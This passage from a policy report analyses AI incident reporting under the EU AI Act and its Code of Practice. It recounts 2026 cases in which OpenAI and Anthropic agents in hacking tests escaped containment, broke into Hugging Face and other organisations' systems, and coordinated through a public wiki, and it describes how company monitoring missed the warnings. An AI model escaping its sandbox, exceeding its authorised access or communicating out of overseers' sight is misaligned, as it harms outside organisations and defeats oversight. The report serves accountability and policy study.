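The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other lawsuits followed. A company facing such lawsuits would want a documented way of handling reports of harm regardless of AI regulation. OpenAI had also described an incident process to the OECD before the Code was finished.

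An internal plan with dated revisions would be the best evidence of a separate effect, but no company has published one. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to credit EU law with the duties that exist nowhere else, such as the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and the five-year retention period. The general improvement in incident plans probably has several causes, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

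### Before and after, component by component

Only OpenAI published enough in both periods for every component to be compared. In the table, "existing" means the company described the practice before 10 July 2025, "adapted" means it extended something it already had, and "new" means no earlier version is public.

| Component | Before 10 July 2025 | Afterwards | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
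| Definition | Logged "significant reported incidents", with no definition | Internal definitions in the response plan, plus those in EU and California law | New legal definitions; OpenAI's own wording is unknown | Published law; self-described plan |
| Detection | User forms, bug bounty, misuse investigators, on-call security staff | Also the press, regulators and off-platform activity | Adapted | Published lists; self-described in operation |
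| Record | Triage logs, root cause reviews, corrective actions, risk register | Root cause, scope and impact; a retrospective if needed | Existing | Self-described in both periods |
| Internal escalation | On-call staff for security; Safety Advisory Group for urgent severe risks | Severity rating and notice to teams under the plan; Irish board oversees EU risks | Adapted | Published outline; self-described in operation |
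| Report to authorities | "Regulatory or legal disclosures, where required" | Legal check for every AI safety incident, then a report if required | New for harm caused by a model | Published promise; use unknown |
| Deadline | None for model incidents; 72 hours for personal data breaches | 2 to 15 days in the EU; 15 days or 24 hours in California | New | Published law |
| Retention | No period | At least 5 years under the Code; no period in OpenAI's text | New | Published rule; practice unknown |

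The "record" row is the least certain. OpenAI's April 2025 answers to the OECD and section 2.6 probably describe the same system at different lengths, but the OECD answers were more specific in some ways, so a strict reader could conclude that the company now promises less. OpenAI cited information security standards in both texts, which suggests that it built its incident process around security and then added model behaviour, though it hasn't said so.

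Changes to detection mostly connected channels that already existed. OpenAI was reading the news and receiving support tickets long before July 2025. In section 2.6, it adds a single plan for handling warnings from any of these channels. If the plan works, it could matter more than any new channel, because in several of the 2025 cases a person or system had already detected the warning.

A similar comparison is only partly possible for Anthropic. Its channels for user reports, misuse detection and noncompliance process all existed before the cut-off. It had also promised to run exercises for incident scenarios, but its main policy no longer includes that promise. Anthropic published its response plan for safety incidents after the cut-off, but it had briefly mentioned such procedures as early as 2023, so the plan may be adapted from older material. The duty to report and the deadlines are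 new for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Does the Code demand too much?

Soon after the Code came out, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) wrote that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". CSET based this on reviews that had found companies' risk management weak. Almost no companies had defined how much risk was acceptable, and fewer than half of those in one review reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale threats such as bioterrorism.

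Those reasons are about testing and risk thresholds, and CSET mentions incident reporting only briefly. Its phrase "far beyond" fits the legal check, the deadlines and the retention period, which had no public counterpart for harm caused by a model, at least among the four leading developers. The phrase is too strong for detection and internal records, given what OpenAI had told the OECD three months earlier. CSET also expected the Code to have effects outside Europe, since a company is unlikely to train a separate model for each jurisdiction. This argument works less well for incident reports, because a company can use one model everywhere and still file reports only where the law requires them.

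The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to write the reports, warned in a May 2026 brief that vague terms will lead one company to report what another ignores, making the data hard to compare. The Forum wants definitions specific enough for every company to apply in the same way, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm. The brief is about reporting rules in general and doesn't name the Code, but the Code has features it warns against.

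The Forum has a point about definitions. Applying Article 3(49) to five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 produces answers such as "probably" and "arguable", and company lawyers would presumably dispute several of them. The number of reports could also be large, and the Forum is right that being able to receive them does not guarantee being able to act on them. OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the company came to suspect that its chatbot had led to a serious illness in one of every thousand of those cases, it would have 560 incidents to consider for reporting, though many would be outside the EU. The rule on grouping similar incidents would reduce the paperwork, but officials would still have to decide which cases needed attention.

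A narrower definition also has drawbacks. The categories in California's SB 53 are much more concrete, but they would probably produce few reports and would exclude most of the harm that people allege chatbots have caused. It would be better for the Commission to publish worked examples for general-purpose models, as it did in its draft guidance for high-risk systems. That would make the definition easier to apply without limiting it to catastrophes.

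The case against short deadlines is weaker, because the Code doesn't require a root cause analysis in the first report. OpenAI also met a tighter limit when it notified the Irish authority of the ChatGPT leak in 2023. Tracing a chatbot's part in a death is harder than counting leaked records, but the Code allows ten days for that, counted from when the company knows its model was involved. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure is the hardest to meet, but a short, incomplete notice may help people trying to restore a power grid in a way that a complete one a month later will not.

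CSET complains that outsiders will see too little. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances, and they send incident reports to the authorities in confidence. Outsiders will therefore have difficulty settling the argument over volume. The Commission could help, without naming companies, by publishing how many reports it receives, which kinds of harm they cover, and how often it acts on one.

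## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection and reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. To measure how good a model is at hacking, developers switch off some of its usual safeguards and try to keep it off the internet, but in these cases the models got online. Nobody died, and both companies published enough detail to show how long they took to notice and whom they told.

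### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in a technical report of 26 August that its agents compromised parts of the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first, and wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. The company had also told the police but didn't know whose AI it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

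OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in a hacking test. On 20 July, OpenAI staff connected that test with the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

There had been warnings before the intrusion into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, responders traced activity flagged by a monitoring tool to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, another alert led responders to find an intruder with administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The hacking tests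 resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion.

OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw on 6 July, one day after that discovery. Companies' long-standing routine for reporting software flaws worked here, but the agents' behaviour didn't fit a routine. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It is adding severity-based triggers for this kind of behaviour to its incident response plan.

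OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an incident is easier to detect after it has been studied. The alert also wouldn't have helped if the person who received it had made the same decision as the on-call staff on 27 June.

The European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, points out that almost everything the public knows about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face's own disclosure provides a partial check on the later dates, but not on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

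### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic found its incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days.

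Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data.

Anthropic deserves credit for searching its records, since neither of those two victims had complained. But those records had existed for months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly. OpenAI had a similar problem with its logs in the ChatGPT data leak of 2023. Keeping records makes a good report possible, but a reporting deadline can't start until somebody reads them.

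The review is also an argument for public disclosure. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office and Hugging Face, as the Code would have allowed, Anthropic might not have searched its records that week, and the organisations it contacted might still not have known.

### Incidents that outsiders made public

According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Their findings were public by 7 September, about four months after the first edit.

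On 11 September, independent researchers published a second case, in which OpenAI agents allegedly targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports OpenAI's reply that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company said it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

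Three more cases also came to light late. In June, an OpenAI agent was involved in an incident with a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it in September. Google confirmed in September that incidents had occurred during tests in May. Meta disclosed an incident in August. The three-month gap in the Medicare case could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice the incident or slow to tell the government. Knowing which would require the date on which OpenAI found out.

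The table leaves a dash where a date or an answer is uncertain.

| Case (2026) | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected or to a government | Public disclosure | Interval | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; European Commission by 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 9 days to discovery, 10 to OpenAI's disclosure | The victim |
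| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | Organisations from 27 July; European Commission by 30 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days to discovery of the earliest | The developer |
| OpenAI agents and DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | — | No report to the AI Office, according to Euractiv | By 7 September | About 4 months from first edit to publication | Outside researchers, as far as is known |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | May | — | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 11 September | About 4 months to publication | Outside researchers, as far as is known |
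| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | June | — | Australian government in September | — | About 3 months to notice | — |
| Google's test incidents | May | — | — | September | About 4 months to confirmation | — |
| Meta's incident | — | — | — | August | — | — |

In the two cases with precise dates, nearly all the delay came before discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day of discovery, and Anthropic began notifying organisations three days after.

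### When the Code's clock would have started

The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied to both cases, OpenAI, which made the connection on 20 July, would have had to report by 25 July. Commission officials say they heard from OpenAI before the incident became public on 21 July, so OpenAI was on time if its notice contained what a first report requires.

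If the five days had run from the start of the intrusion, the deadline would have been 16 July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

Counting five days from 24 July, Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said Anthropic, too, had informed them before it went public on 30 July. The officials didn't give the day, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the limit. If the five days had run from the event itself, they would have ended by 5 May at the latest. Under the awareness rule, a company could fail to notice a breach for three months and still report it on time.

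It makes sense for the reporting deadline to run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for data breaches also runs from awareness. If the deadline ran from the incident itself, a company would be in breach as soon as it discovered an old one, which would give it a strong reason not to conduct searches like Anthropic's review.

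A company that leaves its test records unread still benefits from the awareness rule. The Code requires companies to monitor and keep records, but it doesn't specify how quickly they must notice an intrusion by their own agents.

It can also be hard to say when a company became aware. At OpenAI, an internal team knew about unauthorised internet access in May, and the on-call staff knew about suspicious activity in a test in June. On 5 July responders found that an internal service had been compromised, and they apparently understood that agents were involved, since they revoked the agents' credentials. If the compromise of OpenAI's own service was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. That is an aggressive reading, because as far as OpenAI knew, no outsider had yet been harmed. But the deadline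 can depend on whether what a few engineers know counts as what the company knows.

The AI Office would need the internal dates to examine any of this, but its template doesn't appear to have a field for when a company became aware of an incident. OpenAI published its dates in a report five weeks after the disclosure, but most companies won't publish a report for most incidents.

### What the AI Office has received

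At least one report to the AI Office is publicly known. On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification about the Hugging Face incident, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He gave no details. Euractiv also counts the notification as a report to the AI Office. OpenAI sent it before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so the company was not responding to an immediate threat of a fine.

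Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but he wouldn't say when it had arrived. ABC Color presented this as a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident. Regnier, as quoted, didn't specify which incident the report concerned, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report or a later update to it. Euractiv's account is probably right, since it is later and more specific.

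A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company hadn't filed a formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That inference is fair, but the narrow reading may also be correct. If the agents did nothing worse than use a public website in ways its owners didn't want, the event was a near miss at most, and no report was due.

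The wiki incident could still belong in the final report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which has to cover related patterns. The agents on the wiki were active until nine days before the intrusion, so if OpenAI knew about them, the AI Office could reasonably expect the report to mention them. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the reports are confidential.

Anthropic's position is less certain than OpenAI's. The officials said both companies had informed them "bilaterally", which could mean a formal incident report or a telephone call. Neither company has published what it sent.

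The Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Euronews also reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found those documents insufficient. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, hadn't verified this independently.

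### Do incidents inside company tests count?

The companies may not have had to report these incidents at all. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

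Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of this exemption, and lawyers cited by Constantin also think that testing isn't covered. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

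*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes a position between these two, arguing that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be. The facts of the case suggest why the answer could change. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, but OpenAI's agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European Digital SME Alliance notes was already on sale in Europe. The exemption is hard to apply to a model already on the market. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion.

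The reference to a model's "development" in recital 115 supports a broader duty, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and can't override an article. The recital and the article are consistent if "development" means further work on a model that is already on the market, which would again leave out unreleased prototypes.

Even if the Act covers tests, the harm may not meet its definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Stolen credentials are serious for a company, but it is doubtful whether they amount to serious harm to property. The Code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches covers more than that definition, but a company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute that the rule applies to it. In the Medicare case, it is also unclear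 whether harm in Australia would count.

The exemption made sense when the main danger of an unreleased model was that it might turn out badly. It is harder to defend for tests in which developers deliberately remove safeguards from their most capable models. According to MLex, lawmakers were already discussing in September whether to change the Act. For now, the AI Office can ask questions without first proving that a serious incident took place. By mid-October it had announced no breach of the Act by either company, and Hardwareluxx noted that even the legal form of its requests wasn't public. The Commission can also send a request only after it hears about a problem, which in the RubyGems case took about four months and depended on outside researchers.
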